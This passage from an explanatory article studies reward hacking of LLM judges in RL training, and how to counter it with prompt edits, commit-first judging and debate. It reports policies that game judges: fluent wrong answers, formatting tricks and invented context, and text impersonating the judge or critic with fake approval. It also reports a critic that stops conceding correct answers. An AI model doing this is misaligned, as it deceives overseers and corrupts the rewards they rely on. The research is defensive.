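| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

In every family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting more wrong answers than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so size is a poor predictor of this across families. The best judge in the table prevented a decline but produced no improvement. The lack of improvement isn't entirely due to the judge, because this policy didn't improve detectably even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. A policy three times as large gained 5.4 points from that reward, but no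 judge gave it a detectable gain.

The exploits here were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. It's hard to see what criterion a developer could add to catch this, since the judge's only instruction was already to decide whether the final answer was correct.

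### A sudden jump on SimpleQA

A judge can make such mistakes even when its prompt contains the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a set of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. GPT-4o used a long grading prompt from OpenAI to compare each answer with the reference answer, and Qwen3-4B got 1 point for each answer GPT-4o marked correct.

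After about 400 steps, the policy's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had never trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Its HotpotQA score jumped at the same time. None of the other 15 runs did anything similar. GPT-4o graded both tests as well as the training answers, so Su looked for evidence that didn't depend on its verdicts:

1. *Search for the reference answer.* On 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the final policy's answers correct. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its main words.
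2. *Grade the same answers again.* Five repeats gave scores between 32% and 34%, so the judge was consistently wrong rather than noisy.
3. *Compare the style with other runs.* On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had headers, against at most 22% in any other run. An invented "Key context" section appeared in 55%, against at most 13%.
4. *Change the format and grade again.* GPT-4o added headers and bullet points to the untrained model's SimpleQA answers, with instructions to leave the content alone. The model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

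Su's table shows that 6.7% is the share of all 150 answers that contained the reference, not the share of "correct" answers, as the post's summary says. Of the roughly 47 answers that GPT-4o marked correct, about 15% contained the reference, so 85% still apparently didn't deserve the mark. Su doesn't explain why the final score in this sample is 31.3% when the score on the training chart reached about 95%.

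The first check is the most convincing and the easiest to run. The fourth is weaker than it looks because the model that reformatted the answers could also have corrected some of them. GPT-5 raised the untrained model's score further, to 20.0%, but it may have done so by formatting the answers better or by knowing more of them. Repeating the first check on the reformatted answers would help settle this, as would adding the headers with a program. The policy's own "Key context" sections also changed the content of its answers, adding made-up background that could make a wrong answer look well supported.

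Su then replaced the judge with what the post calls a simpler one. The old prompt had worked examples and detailed rules for cases such as typos and hedged answers. The new five-line prompt asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer. The judge now runs at temperature 0 instead of 0.5. The post doesn't name a new model, so the swap may have been a prompt edit that removed instructions.

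Su has seen no reward hacking in many later runs, which is encouraging, but hacking was also rare before the change. Twelve of the original runs used GPT-4o's question-answering reward, and one of them hacked it. If each run had a 1-in-12 chance of hacking, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no hacking in 12 new runs even with the old judge. It would take 35 runs without hacking to bring that chance below 5%. Repeating the run that failed, with several random seeds and both prompts, would be a better test. The new judge also grades training and evaluation, so the search for reference answers is still worth running.

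### Making the judge answer first

When there's no reference answer, the judge can produce its own. Zhou first added a prompt instruction to recompute the solution before judging it, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own final answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of them, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

If the judge's answer is truly independent and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore has a ceiling:

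$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - a$$

Here $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. In Zhou's experiment the ceiling was about 7%, and the 71.9% rate is about ten times that, so the judge's recomputed "own" solution must often have followed the answer it was supposed to check. When the commit-first procedure supplied the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout.

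The method works only if the judge can solve the problems and the answers are short enough to match exactly. A judge that solves only half of the problems will also reject many correct answers. The method offers much less protection on open-ended requests. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, and Liu and colleagues' second policy still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

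### Debate in mathematics

In debate, the judge weighs an opponent's criticism along with the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate for training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts. They chose competition-style math problems because an answer key could show when the judge was wrong, but they did not use the key in the reward.

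One policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who read it and wrote a short critique. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers took eight independent verdicts each time. If six of the eight favored Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's 0.25. Both roles reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text.

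Each update trained the policy in both roles. For each problem, the system picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it and compared their rewards. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would use only Alice's first answer after training, so users wouldn't have to wait for a debate.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy as Alice alone, with the same judge and no critique. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. In one problem, the task was to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 was already done. The policy answered 128, but the correct count is 704. It had assumed that letter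 9 would always be typed first after lunch, when it could also be typed later or already be finished. It filled the rest of its solution with made-up approval from the judge and Bob. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it, although its prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language. During training, the judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
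|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The 2-point gain is small and less certain than it looks, because the calculation behind it treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is hard to use. The comparison used three runs with the judge alone and four with debate.

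Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate works. A plausible explanation is that Bob can gain by exposing a trick that fools the judge, and he keeps learning as Alice does. Preliminary tests support this, since debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and ended in worse hacking.

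### What debate costs

Bob can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

Bob's reward affected its behavior more than its instructions did. One prompt told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge ruled against Alice, and by the end it rarely conceded. A prompt can't be relied on to steer a model whose training rewards the opposite behavior, though it can steer the judge throughout a run because the judge's weights don't change.

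Debate also learns more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch went toward improving Alice's solutions. Debate also requires a critique for every solution and more complicated training code. Using separate models for Alice and Bob would avoid interference between the roles but double the memory needed.

A second exchange, in which Alice replies to Bob, helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. With the weakened judge and the extra reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with one critique. The judge became more accurate even though Alice wasn't especially honest in the extra reply, using capital letters and accusing Bob of misconduct.

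A developer can check in advance whether a critic is likely to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems without training them. For three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that wrote the answer. It made no detectable difference for the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to summarise. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the check needs only a few hundred answers with known results.

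All of this evidence comes from problems with definite answers. For essays or advice, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge instead of an answer key. The invented policies in Liu and colleagues' study show how that could go wrong.

### A new judge or a new prompt

| Remedy | How soon it takes effect | Added cost | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the criteria | Next training step, after checks on labelled answers | Very little | A fault that the judge can recognise but the prompt omits or rewards |
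| Shorten the grading prompt | Next training step, after the same checks | None, and each call is cheaper | Errors in a simple comparison with a reference answer |
| Have the judge answer first | Next training step, if the judge can solve the problems | One full solution per verdict | Plausible wrong answers |
| Train a reasoning judge | Days | Judge training, then much longer verdicts | Hasty scoring that misses faults |
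| Debate | A new run with new training code | A critique for every answer, and slower learning | Tricks that nobody has named yet |

The compute required differs by orders of magnitude. Training one reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the hardware and times that Liu and colleagues report. A full policy run then used 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, half for the policy and half for the judge. A judge that compared answers in pairs made training about six times slower. Using an existing reasoning model avoids training a judge, but when the researchers tried this with Qwen3-4B, the policies barely improved.

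It therefore makes sense to try a prompt edit first and test it on saved answers. If the new sentence names the fault and the judge marks it correctly, neither the judge nor its procedure needs replacing. If the judge still misses the fault after two or three careful rewordings, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the invented policies, more rewording probably won't help, and the next test should be a different judge on the same answers. Debate makes most sense when the model being trained finds new exploits faster than anyone can describe them and a critic can spot the errors.

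A developer who replaces the judge has to measure its scores and false-positive rates again, just as after a prompt edit. The saved answers that exposed the old judge's faults are a good first test for the new one, but they can't reveal weaknesses that only the new judge has. Finding those takes a short training run, the same one used after a prompt edit.
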